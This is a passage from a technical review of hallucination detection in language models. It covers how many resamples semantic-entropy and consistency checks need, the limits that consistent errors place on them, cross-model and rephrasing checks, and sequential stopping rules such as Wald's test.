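These gains are smaller than in the earlier example of chance agreement, where going from five resamples to ten raised AUROC from 0.84 to 0.95. In that example, the leading answer had a probability of 80% on every question the model got wrong, but real errors are more mixed. The next table assumes that 40% of wrong answers come from questions where the model's answers vary widely, 20% from questions where they vary somewhat, and 40% from questions where they hardly vary. It still assumes that the answers never vary on questions the model gets right.

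| Probability of the leading meaning | Share of wrong answers | Disagreement seen, N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40% | 99% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% |
| 0.99 | 40% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| **AUROC for the mixture** | | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

Five resamples are enough to detect nearly all the scattered errors. The next five mostly help with the middle group, which is small, and detecting errors in the last group would take hundreds of resamples. In this example, going from five to ten resamples raises the AUROC by about 0.03, similar to the gain Pan and colleagues measured for plain entropy.

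The scoring method also affects where the curve flattens. Manakul and colleagues found that the version of SelfCheckGPT based on word counts needed the most resamples. The best form of this version scores a sentence by its rarest word, on the assumption that a word missing from the resamples was probably invented. But an accurate sentence can contain words that the resamples replace with synonyms. Suppose a sentence has ten such words, and each has a 50% chance of appearing in any given resample. The chance that at least one of them is missing from every resample is 48% with four resamples and about 1% with ten. A language model acting as judge can recognize a paraphrase, so the resamples don't need to repeat the exact word.

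Scoring methods perform very differently even with the same number of resamples. Wang and colleagues tested several on HotpotQA, using five answers per question from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.55, the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT 0.70, SINdex 0.78 and RACE 0.81. No sweep described here shows a gain from extra resamples close to the 0.26 gap between the best and worst of these methods.

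Extra answers also can't make up for a badly chosen question. Bouchard and colleagues tried a version of the biography method with one question per claim and five resampled answers to each. Its best AUROC for each model and dataset was between 0.56 and 0.65, while comparing the claims directly with whole resampled answers gave 0.67 to 0.79. For the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor, asking for her profession invites several correct answers, including comedian and writer, like the earlier question about jurors.

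Detection levels off sooner for long answers, possibly because a resample often leaves out a true fact, and the first few resamples mainly correct for such omissions. If each resample has a 50% chance of mentioning the fact, two resamples both omit it 25% of the time, but five all omit it only 3% of the time. Omission is less of a problem with short answers, because every resample has to address the question. Detection there is limited by the chance that a rare alternative answer never appears, which shrinks more slowly as resamples are added.

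Detectors need more samples at lower temperatures, because less likely answers appear less often. Suppose a model chooses between two one-token answers, with probabilities of 70% and 30% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.6, the setting Muhammed and colleagues used, the probabilities become 80% and 20%. The number of resamples needed for a 95% chance of seeing the less likely answer at least once rises from 9 to 14.

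Some sampling settings remove alternatives. Farquhar and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which in their setup keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 90% probability. If one token alone has more than 90%, the software always picks it, so more resamples can't reveal the alternatives at that position. They report that their method isn't particularly sensitive to such details. Manakul, Sawczyn, Wang and their respective colleagues all resampled at temperature 1, and Bouchard and colleagues also used a single temperature, so these experiments don't show how the best number of samples changes with temperature.

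### Strict limits on false alarms require more samples

AUROC averages over every possible threshold, but a developer has to pick one. If users will tolerate only a few false alarms, extra resamples can improve detection more than the gain in AUROC indicates.

Suppose each resample differs from the main answer 5% of the time when that answer is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. The developer wants to flag no more than 5% of right answers. Even with only five resamples, 23% of right answers would have at least one that differs, so the detector must require more than one differing resample to flag an answer.

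| Resamples | Dissenting resamples required | Right answers flagged | Wrong answers caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2% | 47% | 0.85 |
| 10 | 3 | 1% | 62% | 0.94 |
| 20 | 4 | 2% | 89% | 0.99 |

Going from 10 to 20 resamples raises the AUROC by only 0.05, but it raises the share of wrong answers caught by 28 percentage points. Real gains would be smaller because some wrong answers hardly vary. Even so, extra resamples may still help at a strict threshold when the AUROC curve is flat.

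### Are the later gains larger than the error bars?

As far as the published figures allow a comparison, the gains from extra samples are mostly within the margin of error. SelfCheckGPT reports its results for 4 and 20 resamples without error bars. With 238 passages, a correlation of 0.78 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.73 to 0.83 by the standard formula, and the two-point gain from the extra resamples is well inside it. Farquhar and colleagues left out standard errors on purpose, arguing that the spread of results depends more on the chosen models and datasets than on the method.

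The gain of 0.034 that Pan and colleagues found between five and ten samples is about as large as the margin of error in *BEACON* (2026), which combines semantic entropy with other signals. Pan and colleagues' figure is an average, though, so it is steadier than a single result. *BEACON* reports an AUROC of 0.794 with a 95% interval of 0.763 to 0.825, and changing only the random split between training and test data moved its AUROC between 0.794 and 0.825. For semantic entropy, *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) reports spreads mostly between 0.1 and 5 points on a 100-point scale.

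These margins are somewhat too wide for comparing two budgets, because both budgets use the same questions and much of the error cancels out. Farquhar and colleagues tested 400 questions per dataset. If half the answers are wrong and the AUROC is 0.79, the margin on a single result is about 0.04 either way. If the errors in the two AUROCs are correlated at 0.9, the margin on the difference is about 0.02. Detecting a gain of 0.01 would take at least 1,600 questions with graded answers.

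## Which errors does no number of resamples reveal?

Resampling can't expose a wrong answer that never changes. If a model gives one wrong meaning with probability 1, every resample lands in the same cluster and the entropy is 0 at any N. If the probability is 0.99, the entropy estimate approaches about 0.06 nats as N grows, which is lower than the entropy of many right answers.

More resamples give a more precise estimate of how consistently the model answers. A hundred matching answers rule out, at 95% confidence, a model that departs from its usual answer more than 3% of the time. But they don't show whether that answer is right. If it is wrong, a user who treats agreement as a sign of truth will become more confident in the error.

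Suppose a model gets 30% of questions wrong. On 40% of those it always repeats the same wrong answer, and on the rest each resample has a 50% chance of matching the main answer. On questions it gets right, its answer never varies. If the check passes an answer only when every resample matches it, 23% of the passed answers are wrong with one resample, 19% with two and 15% with five, and the share stays above 14.6% however many resamples are drawn.

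AUROC has a similar limit. Let $h$ be the share of wrong answers whose resamples all fall into one cluster. As in the earlier example of chance agreement, those answers can at best tie with the right ones, so

$$\text{AUROC} \le (1-h) + \frac{h}{2} = 1 - \frac{h}{2}$$

More resamples reduce $h$ only until the errors that never vary are all that remain.

### One cluster, wrong answer

Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY measured this share on seven question sets. They used GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B, with ten responses per question at temperature 1 by default. The share of hallucinated questions with all their responses in one cluster ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99% on summaries of synthetic financial texts. By the formula above, the AUROC can be at most 0.805 on AmbigQA and 0.505 on the summaries.

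With GPT-5.4, discrete semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62. The table compares it with other scores from the same responses. The AmbigQA result is well below its limit, probably because right answers to ambiguous questions vary too.

| Question set | Questions | Discrete semantic entropy | Graded similarity | TopK | CoCoA | Gated | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law facts | 200 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
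| AmbigQA | 198 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| HotpotQA | 199 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| SQuAD | 200 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Handwritten cheques (20 responses) | 154 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Financial summaries | 171 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Questions on long documents | 30 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

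The graded score, Von Neumann entropy, is computed from the similarities between responses, without clustering them. For two responses with similarity $s$, it is the entropy of the probabilities $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. A similarity of 0.99 gives 0.03 nats, and a similarity of 0.95 gives 0.12 nats. A clustering threshold of 0.90 would put the two responses in one cluster in both cases, giving a score of 0.

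The other four scores need log-probability access. TopK averages the uncertainty in the token probabilities over all the responses and adds the variance in confidence between responses. For GPT-5.4, it used only the variance because the API returned just one candidate per token. CoCoA multiplies the main answer's token uncertainty by its average dissimilarity to the resamples. Gated uses semantic entropy when there are several clusters and a classifier on token features when there is only one. Stacked feeds both kinds of information to one classifier for every question.

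Gated and Stacked both need labelled examples of hallucinations from the same kind of task. Stacked led or tied in 11 of the 26 usable combinations of model and question set, and Gated in three. Mixing two scales may make Gated less accurate, since it ranks one question's entropy against a classifier's probability for another.

Token probabilities reveal only some of the hidden errors. Among single-cluster questions, the median TopK score was higher for hallucinations than for right answers on six of the seven sets. But depending on the set, between 21% and 56% of these hallucinations scored below the median for right answers. An uninformative score would put 50% there, so TopK helped a lot on some sets and not at all on others.

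### When the clustering hides a difference

The cheque and summary results suggest that some of these errors weren't truly consistent. Discrete semantic entropy was at chance on both sets, while graded similarity reached 0.77 and 0.75 on the same responses. The responses must have differed, at least in wording, and the clustering discarded the difference.

Pawar and colleagues clustered responses by embedding similarity, which compares numerical summaries of two texts, instead of testing entailment. They counted two responses as the same if their similarity reached a threshold between 0.80 and 0.95, depending on the question set. Two cheque amounts that differ by a digit, or two long summaries that differ in one figure, could easily reach that threshold. A stricter test might separate them, so the 39% to 99% range probably overstates how often the models repeated exactly the same error. However,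 graded similarity did little better than chance on SQuAD and the finance and law questions, so a finer comparison of meanings wouldn't have helped much there.

Ten responses gave the highest average AUROC over the six text sets, but the best number between 3 and 20 varied from set to set, so adding responses didn't consistently help. On the cheques, though, the best semantic score generally improved with more responses for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. That would make sense if the responses differed in ways that clustering missed, but an external evaluator scored those runs and the team couldn't fully verify its scoring.

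Raising the sampling temperature did not reliably help either. On HotpotQA, as the temperature rose from 0.5 to 1.2, the share of questions with a single cluster fell from 89% to 79%, and Stacked's average AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.71. On AmbigQA, the same increase lowered its average AUROC from 0.70 to 0.46.

The question sets are too small to rank methods with close scores. The paper gives confidence intervals for GPT-4.1-mini, and on every set the leading method's interval overlaps that of at least one competitor. On the 30 long-document questions, the leader's interval runs from 0.53 to 0.92. Some gaps are clearer. On the finance and law questions, TopK's interval (0.66 to 0.81) lies entirely above that of discrete semantic entropy (0.42 to 0.59).

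### Asking the question in other words

Resampling with the same prompt draws every answer from the same distribution, whereas rephrasing the question can change that distribution. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answered no every time it was asked "Is 3691 a prime number?", citing false factors such as 7 and 13. The same model correctly answered yes to "Is the number 3691 prime?"

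Their method works like this:

1. A model writes ten questions that mean the same as the original, and a second prompt filters out any that don't.
2. The target model answers each rephrased question once.
3. A model judges whether each new question-and-answer pair is equivalent to the original pair. Comparing whole pairs matters because "no" to one wording can mean the same as "yes" to another.
4. The score is the share of pairs that aren't equivalent.

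For GPT-3.5, replacing ten ordinary resamples with answers to ten rephrasings of the question raised AUROC from 0.74 to 0.81 on 250 HotpotQA questions and from 0.71 to 0.77 on 250 questions from Natural Questions. GPT-4 and PaLM 2, a Google model, gained 5 to 8 points on the same datasets. Both methods sample the same number of answers, but rephrasing also needs calls to write and filter the questions. The gains diminished after about five rephrasings, and Zhang and colleagues suggest using two to four.

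SAC3's most striking results deserve less weight. On questions about prime numbers and US senators, rephrasing raised the AUROC from 0.66 and 0.56 to over 0.99. But every number in the first set was prime, and the wrong answers were synthetic statements that the number wasn't prime. A model that answered yes to every rephrased question would have scored perfectly even if it couldn't recognize a prime. The senator set has the same weakness, because the right answer is always no.

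Rephrasing the question is most likely to expose an error when the model can produce the right answer under some other prompt. Such errors occur even at high certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) gives examples in which a model had the relevant knowledge but gave a wrong answer with high probability and low semantic entropy. In *HACK* (2025), between 9% and 43% of hallucinations on questions where the model had the knowledge came with high certainty, depending on the model, prompt and certainty measure. A misconception learned from the training data would be harder to expose by rephrasing, since the model may repeat it under any wording.

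### Asking other models

When a model repeats an error in every sample, another model may not share it. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked at questions on which Qwen2.5 14B gave the same wrong answer every time. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them.

*Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) estimated the limit of hallucination detection from one model's resamples by training a neural network on the entailment scores between all pairs of ten resamples. The best existing formulas came close to the network's AUROC, which suggests that a better formula would gain little from the same scores. Adding answers from a second model raised the limit, even when that model was weaker than the first. With Llama 3 70B as the second model, the largest gains in AUROC averaged 0.07 to 0.10. However, the combined check used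 more calls, because it added ten answers from the second model.

A fairer test keeps the number of calls fixed. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) did this in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, using five open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their cross-model score is the average dissimilarity between the tested model's answers and those of all five models. The table shows AUROC on the TriviaQA dataset.

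| Model under test | 5 calls to that model | 20 calls to that model | 5 calls, one to each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Granite 3.0 8B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.90 |

Five calls spread over five models had a higher AUROC than 20 calls to one model in every row, by 0.08 to 0.16. The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. With ten calls on each side, the advantage was 0.09 to 0.17 in this experiment but only 0.02 to 0.09 in the paper's main results, which also used TriviaQA and ten calls. Each dataset had 100 questions, so a single AUROC has a margin of error of about ±0.09.

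Cross-model disagreement is also ambiguous, because the other models may be wrong. Llama 3.1 8B was the most accurate of the five models on a set of school mathematics problems, and the cross-model score lowered the AUROC for it from 0.73 to 0.63. On NQ-Open, the AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.71. Hamidieh and colleagues found that the approach works best when a question has one right answer that the models phrase similarly. On SimpleQA, it raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

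The two teams disagree about when to consult another model. To save money, Xue and colleagues do so only when the first model's consistency score is in a middle range. If its resamples largely agree, they accept its answer. Hamidieh and colleagues object that this skips confident errors, where a second model helps most. In their data, disagreement between models best separated wrong answers from right ones when the model under test was most consistent.

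The savings reported in *Verify when Uncertain* give the objection some support. Keeping 95% of the gain required consulting the second model on 72% to 87% of questions, so the "middle range" had to cover most questions. Keeping 70% of the gain required consulting it on 40% to 49%. A developer who adds a second model mainly to catch consistent errors should also use it to check unanimous answers.

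A second model can also help without generating anything. Tan and colleagues fed one model's answer to another and trained a probe, a small classifier, on the second model's hidden states. On Qwen2.5 7B's consistent errors in SciQ, a set of science questions, a probe on Llama 3.1 70B had an AUROC of 0.87, and a probe on Qwen itself had 0.83. The method requires access to only the second model's hidden states, but the probe needs labelled answers for training.

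### Were consistent errors ever the target?

A defender of semantic entropy can reply that Farquhar and colleagues said from the start that it was meant only for confabulations. They attribute consistent errors to other causes, such as misconceptions in the training data or systematic failures of reasoning, and argue that grouping all of these together as hallucinations is unhelpful.

This is a fair response to the criticism that the method is defective because it misses misconceptions. But someone reading the score still can't tell from low entropy whether an answer is right or consistently wrong. A system that shows users every low-entropy answer needs some other protection against consistent errors.

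The boundary between the two kinds of error also depends on what the check varies. Farquhar and colleagues give the random seed as one example of an irrelevant detail, and wording can be another. The error about 3691 persisted through every change of seed but disappeared when the wording changed slightly, so it arguably fits their definition of a confabulation even though resampling could never reveal it.

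They also argued that confabulations were one of the main kinds of error in the models of the time, because semantic entropy predicted wrong answers better than a classifier trained on hidden states, which can in principle detect other kinds of error too. Their average AUROC of 0.79 also supports this. By the formula $1-h/2$, at most 42% of wrong answers, averaged over their experiments, had all ten resamples in one cluster. Those experiments used Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models, so the proportion may be different now.

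### Do stronger models make proportionally more consistent errors?

The most direct evidence comes from Tan and colleagues, who counted consistent and inconsistent errors in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They called an error consistent if all 15 resamples had the same meaning as the temperature-0 answer. On SciQ and TriviaQA, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many or slightly more consistent ones, so consistent errors made up a larger share of the total.

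A detector can get worse as the model improves if the improvement removes mostly inconsistent errors. Suppose a small model makes inconsistent errors on 20% of questions and consistent errors on 8%, and a larger model cuts inconsistent errors to 5% but leaves consistent ones at 8%. Total errors fall from 28% to 13%, but the share of errors that are consistent rises from 29% to 62%, and the highest possible AUROC for semantic entropy falls from 0.86 to 0.69.

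That study sampled at temperature 0.5 rather than the usual 1, which probably inflated its count of consistent errors. For example, if a wrong one-token answer has a probability of 90% at temperature 1 and there is only one alternative, the chance that 15 resamples all repeat it is 21% at temperature 1 but 83% at 0.5.

Semantic entropy's AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54 on the consistent errors alone and 0.82 to 0.92 on the inconsistent ones. The low scores are almost guaranteed by definition, because the study selected the consistent errors for agreement among the sampled answers.

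Other results are mixed. On TriviaQA, Hamidieh and colleagues found that self-consistency's AUROC tended to fall as Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models got larger. Farquhar and colleagues saw no such decline, with AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. In the BNY study, discrete semantic entropy did no worse with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-4.1-mini on most question sets, and it did better on HotpotQA (0.62 against 0.50).

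Recent commercial models also differ a lot in the share of their errors that are consistent. In the two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues ran on SimpleQA, about a third of Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers passed, compared with about two thirds of Claude Opus 4.5's. Those figures include some chance agreement, so the shares of consistent errors are probably lower. A developer can't infer this share from a model's overall strength and would have to measure it on graded questions from the intended task.

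## When can sampling stop because the answers agree?

Drawing a fixed number of samples per question uses as much computation on questions the model always answers the same way as on questions where it guesses. With a stopping rule, the software instead checks after each answer or small batch whether to draw more. Rules based on agreement grew out of majority voting, also called self-consistency, in which a model answers a question many times, often 40, and the software returns the most common answer. Once one answer is far enough ahead, more votes are unlikely to change the result.

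### The Beta rule

Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, turned this idea into a method called Adaptive-Consistency. The software counts the votes for the leading answer, $v_1$, and for the runner-up, $v_2$, and ignores the rest. Let $\theta$ be the leader's long-run share of the votes that go to either of these two answers. Before any votes, the rule treats every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After the votes, $\theta$ has a Beta distribution, and sampling stops when the leader is probably the more common of the two:

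$$P(\theta > 0.5) > 0.95, \qquad \theta \sim \text{Beta}(v_1+1,\ v_2+1)$$

When all $n$ answers agree, this probability is $1 - 0.5^{\,n+1}$. Three matching answers give 0.938, so sampling continues, and four give 0.969, so it stops. If one answer disagrees, sampling can't stop before the seventh answer, because five matching answers and one different answer give only 0.938.

| Votes for the runner-up | Votes the leader needs | Total votes for the two | Probability |
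|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.969 |
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 0.965 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 0.967 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 | 0.954 |

Aggarwal and colleagues tested the rule on 17 sets of reasoning and programming problems with three models. The maximum was 40 samples for reasoning problems and between 50 and 1,000 for programming. On average, the rule needed 3.3 times fewer samples than always voting over the maximum number, and accuracy fell by less than 0.1 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 10 samples on average instead of 40, while the weaker Vicuna-13B needed 22. The largest reduction, 7.9 times, was on true-or-false logic problems, which have few possible answers.

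These savings would be much smaller for a hallucination check, because it uses fewer samples to begin with. Suppose the first four answers agree on 70% of questions, so sampling stops there, and the other 30% use the maximum number of samples. With a maximum of 40, the average is 14.8 samples, a 2.7-fold reduction. With a maximum of ten, the average is 5.8, a 1.7-fold reduction. With a maximum of five, the rule saves only 14% of the samples. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) makes a similar point about voting, where even a rule that cut five samples to two would give at most a 2.5-fold reduction.

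The 0.95 threshold also doesn't guarantee a 5% error rate on every question. If a model gives two answers equally often, the first four samples agree 12.5% of the time, and the rule then selects one answer as the more common even though neither is. Each later check adds another chance to stop by luck. Lee, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSol*, criticize Adaptive-Consistency for this and compare it to repeatedly checking experimental data until a result looks significant.

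### Learning how peaked the answers usually are

The Beta rule starts every question from the same assumption, but a developer who has already sampled a model on similar questions knows roughly how consistent its answers tend to be. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (Huang, Ma and Zhou, 2026) uses this knowledge as a prior. The prior gives a probability for each rank, such as 50% for the most common answer and 20% for the next, without specifying which answer holds which rank.

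With this shape, a lead of $d$ votes makes the observed order of the leader and runner-up $2.5^d$ times as likely as the reverse, because a vote for an answer is 2.5 times as likely if that answer is the 50% one rather than the 20% one. For 95% confidence, the odds must reach 19 to 1, which requires a lead of four votes, since $2.5^3$ is about 16 and $2.5^4$ is about 39. The lead grows by 0.3 votes per sample on average, so this should take about 13 samples.

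That comparison uses only the two leading counts. A full calculation would consider every way of matching the observed answers to the ranks in the prior, and the number of ways grows factorially. Huang and colleagues prove that, as the required confidence approaches 100%, a rule that tracks the top two counts and lumps the other answers together needs no more samples on average than the full calculation. They also simulated a model with eight possible answers, the two most common at 50% and 20%:

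| Confidence threshold | Beta rule | Leading count only | Two leading counts | Full calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 24.6 samples | 13.9 | 12.4 | 12.1 |
| 0.99 | 44.1 samples | 22.4 | 18.1 | 18.1 |

Some of the saving comes from the Beta rule taking more samples than its threshold requires. At the 0.95 threshold, it found the most common answer 99.5% of the time, compared with 96.4% for the rule with two counts. At a threshold of 0.7, the Beta rule took too few samples. It always stopped after one, because a single answer gives a probability of 0.75, and it was right only half the time.

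The runner-up's count matters more when the developer doesn't know how the votes are likely to split. Suppose the two leading answers might have shares of 51% and 10%, or of 49% and 48%. The leading answer gets about half the votes in both cases, so its count can hardly distinguish them, but the runner-up's count soon does.

In a more realistic test, Huang and colleagues used stored answers from several models, 40 per question. They learned the possible shapes from 70% of the questions and tested on the rest, drawing from the stored answers to simulate new samples. The table shows the average number of samples and the answer accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions.

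| Model | Threshold | Beta rule | Learned prior, two counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.95 | 5.3 samples, 87.2% | 1.0 samples, 86.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.99 | 8.0 samples, 87.6% | 6.2 samples, 88.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.95 | 5.1 samples, 86.0% | 1.0 samples, 85.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 7.6 samples, 86.0% | 5.1 samples, 85.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.95 | 7.6 samples, 90.4% | 4.6 samples, 88.6% |
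| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.99 | 12.0 samples, 90.0% | 9.1 samples, 89.3% |

At the 0.99 threshold, the learned prior saves between 23% and 32% of the samples. At 0.95, sampling stops after one answer for two of the models, because their first answer is usually also their most common one. That is sensible for voting but useless for detection, which needs at least two answers to compare.

The method also builds its prior from stored answers, so in a new domain that has none, it falls back on the Beta rule. Huang and colleagues leave open how well the method works with a biased prior.

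### Stopping after two samples

Agreement is stronger evidence when the two answers come from different methods. In *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples*, Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) ask a model to solve each problem once in written steps and once by writing a program, which the software then runs. Written reasoning often contains arithmetic errors, while programs more often use a wrong formula, so the two seldom reach the same wrong number by chance. If the results match, sampling stops. Otherwise the software keeps alternating between the two formats until a written answer matches a program's answer, one answer is clearly ahead under the Beta rule, or the total reaches 40 samples.

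Across five models and five sets of mathematical, financial and table-based problems, sampling stopped after two samples on 78.6% of problems. The average was 4.3 samples, compared with 7.2 for Adaptive-Consistency, and was 9.3 times fewer than the full 40. Accuracy was 85.4%, slightly higher than the 84.6% from voting over 40 written solutions. Mixing the formats explains only part of the reduction in samples. When Saparkhan and colleagues applied only the Beta rule to the same mixture, they needed an average of 8.2 samples. Stopping when the first two written solutions matched was less accurate than stopping when solutions in different formats matched.

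They call an answer "safe" if it is correct or if the full vote would also have been wrong. When answers from different formats matched, they were safe at least 99% of the time for every model. So stopping early rarely loses a correct answer that the full vote would have found, but fewer than 99% of matching answers may be correct.

Some matching answers are wrong because the written solution and the program misread the question in the same way. In the paper's examples, both treat a break-even year as the first profitable one, or a recurring pay rise as a single one. The method also requires a model that is competent in both formats. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters, after extra training in both, scored 49.8% when it stopped at the first match and 51.4% with the full vote over written solutions. Many factual questions, such as a stranger's birthday, involve no calculation for a program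 to perform.

### Why a detector needs a different rule

Hallucination detection requires estimating how often the most common answer occurs, while voting only requires identifying it. Suppose six of a model's first ten answers match, and the other four differ from them and from each other. A lead of six votes to one is enough for the Beta rule to stop sampling. But the discrete semantic entropy is 1.23 nats, high enough for a detector to flag the question at either threshold in the earlier table.

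The Beta rule also stops too soon when the first answers are unanimous. In the earlier example of chance agreement, the leading answer had a probability of 80% on questions the model got wrong. The first four resamples would all agree on 41% of those questions, and the rule would then stop with an entropy of zero. Its AUROC therefore couldn't exceed 0.80, even with a maximum of 40 samples, whereas always drawing ten samples gives 0.95.

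When the answers scatter, the Beta rule has the opposite fault and keeps sampling longer than a detector needs to. If the first few answers all differ, none leads the vote, so sampling has to continue, possibly to the maximum. A detector can stop after those few samples and flag the answer, because the disagreement is already good evidence that the model is guessing.

### Wald's test for high or low agreement

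In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published the sequential probability ratio test, which chooses between two hypotheses and stops sampling as soon as the evidence for either is strong enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) distinguishes such tests from rules that stop once an estimate is precise enough. Those rules would suit a detector that needs an accurate entropy estimate.

To use Wald's test for detection, a developer has to decide what counts as high and low agreement. Suppose high agreement means resamples match the main answer 90% of the time, and low agreement means they match it 50% of the time. Suppose also that the developer accepts a 5% chance of mistaking either for the other.

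After each resample, the software updates the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the 90% hypothesis explains the results than the 50% one. An agreement multiplies the ratio by $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$, and a disagreement multiplies it by $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$. After $a$ agreements and $d$ disagreements,

$$\Lambda = 1.8^a \times 0.2^d$$

Wald's thresholds follow from the accepted error rates. The software clears the answer when $\Lambda$ reaches $0.95/0.05 = 19$, flags it when $\Lambda$ falls to $0.05/0.95$ (about 0.053), and otherwise draws another resample.

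Five straight agreements give a likelihood ratio of 18.9, just below the threshold for accepting the answer, and a sixth raises it to 34, which is enough. Two straight disagreements give 0.04, which is low enough to flag the answer. One disagreement cancels nearly three agreements because a disagreement is one-fifth as likely under the 90% hypothesis as under the 50% one, while an agreement is only 1.8 times as likely.

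| Disagreements so far | Agreements needed to clear | Flag if agreements number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | never |
| 1 | 8 | never |
| 2 | 11 | 0 |
| 3 | 14 | 3 or fewer |
| 4 | 16 | 5 or fewer |

Wald's test needs 8.6 resamples on average when the true agreement rate is 90% and 6.5 when it is 50%, calculated by adding up the probabilities of every possible sequence. Its actual error rates are about 3%, below the 5% target, because the likelihood ratio usually overshoots a threshold instead of landing exactly on it. A test with a fixed number of resamples would need 13 to keep both error rates under 5%. No other test with the same error rates as Wald's needs fewer samples on average at either of these agreement rates.

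Sampling can continue for a long time when the true agreement rate is around 70%, because agreements and disagreements then almost balance. The developer therefore needs a maximum number of samples and a policy for undecided cases, such as treating them as suspect. Drawing resamples one at a time also adds delay. Drawing them in batches reduces the delay but produces some unneeded samples.

The 5% figures apply to judgments about whether answers agree, and don't directly measure whether the answers are true. A wrong answer that the model repeats every time passes the test after six resamples. If a question has several right answers, like the one about jurors, the test may flag a right answer after two resamples.

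### What the calculation assumes

Wald's error rates depend on independent resamples and a constant agreement rate. Separate calls with the same prompt and ordinary random sampling should come close to meeting both conditions. If the model can see its earlier answers, it may repeat them, and their agreement is then much weaker evidence. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, warns that very low temperatures and some forms of caching can also make samples depend on one another.

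The software must also detect when two answers agree. This is easy for numbers and multiple-choice letters, which is one reason studies of voting use them. Aggarwal and colleagues matched final answers directly and acknowledged that this method could miss the true majority in free-form text.

A judge's mistakes can matter more in a sequential test than in a fixed one, because a sequential test may stop after only two comparisons. At the 11% rate of false splits in McCabe and colleagues' clustering, for example, a perfectly consistent model would appear to agree with itself only 89% of the time. If the mistakes were independent, the first two comparisons would both be wrong only about 1% of the time. But if the wording of the main answer causes the mistake, the judge may repeat it in every comparison, and two mistakes at the start would flag a good answer.

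### Few studies test stopping rules on detection

Nearly all published tests of these rules measure whether stopping early preserves the accuracy of a vote. *ConSol*, by Lee and colleagues, also applies Wald's test to voting, using it to check whether the leading answer is more common than the runner-up, with hypotheses of 50.01% and 50%. Compared with taking 40 samples per question, this reduced token use by 64% to 89%, mostly with little change in accuracy.

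They wanted the test to give up early when no answer dominates, which would have made it a kind of detector, because they had noticed that when the leading answer has less than half the votes, neither it nor the runner-up is likely to be right. But with their published settings, Wald's formulas imply that the test stops as soon as the leader is three votes ahead and could declare a tie only after more than 600 votes for each answer, far more than the maximum of 256 samples allows. On one competition problem, a variant of the test drew 63 samples and ended with nine votes for the leader and six for the next answers, although a detector could have flagged the question much earlier.

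*BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test on detection. Its rule can stop sampling early or refuse to answer. It estimates the gap between the shares of the two most common answers, with a margin of error. If the gap is clearly large, sampling continues until there is a run of identical answers, and the rule then returns the most common answer. Otherwise, the rule predicts whether the remaining samples would settle the matter. If so, it uses them all and takes a vote, and if not, it refuses to answer.

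They ran it on stored answers from Qwen2.5 7B to 80 problems from each of two mathematics sets, the easier GSM8K and the harder MATH, with at most 16 samples per problem. Treating each refusal as a flag turns their published counts into detection results:

| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Average samples | 6.2 | 7.8 |
| Problems refused | 15 of 80 | 40 of 80 |
| Wrong answers refused | 5 of 9 | 14 of 21 |
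| Right answers refused | 10 of 71 | 26 of 59 |
| Accuracy on answered problems | 93.8% | 82.5% |
| Accuracy of a 16-sample vote on all problems | 88.8% | 73.8% |

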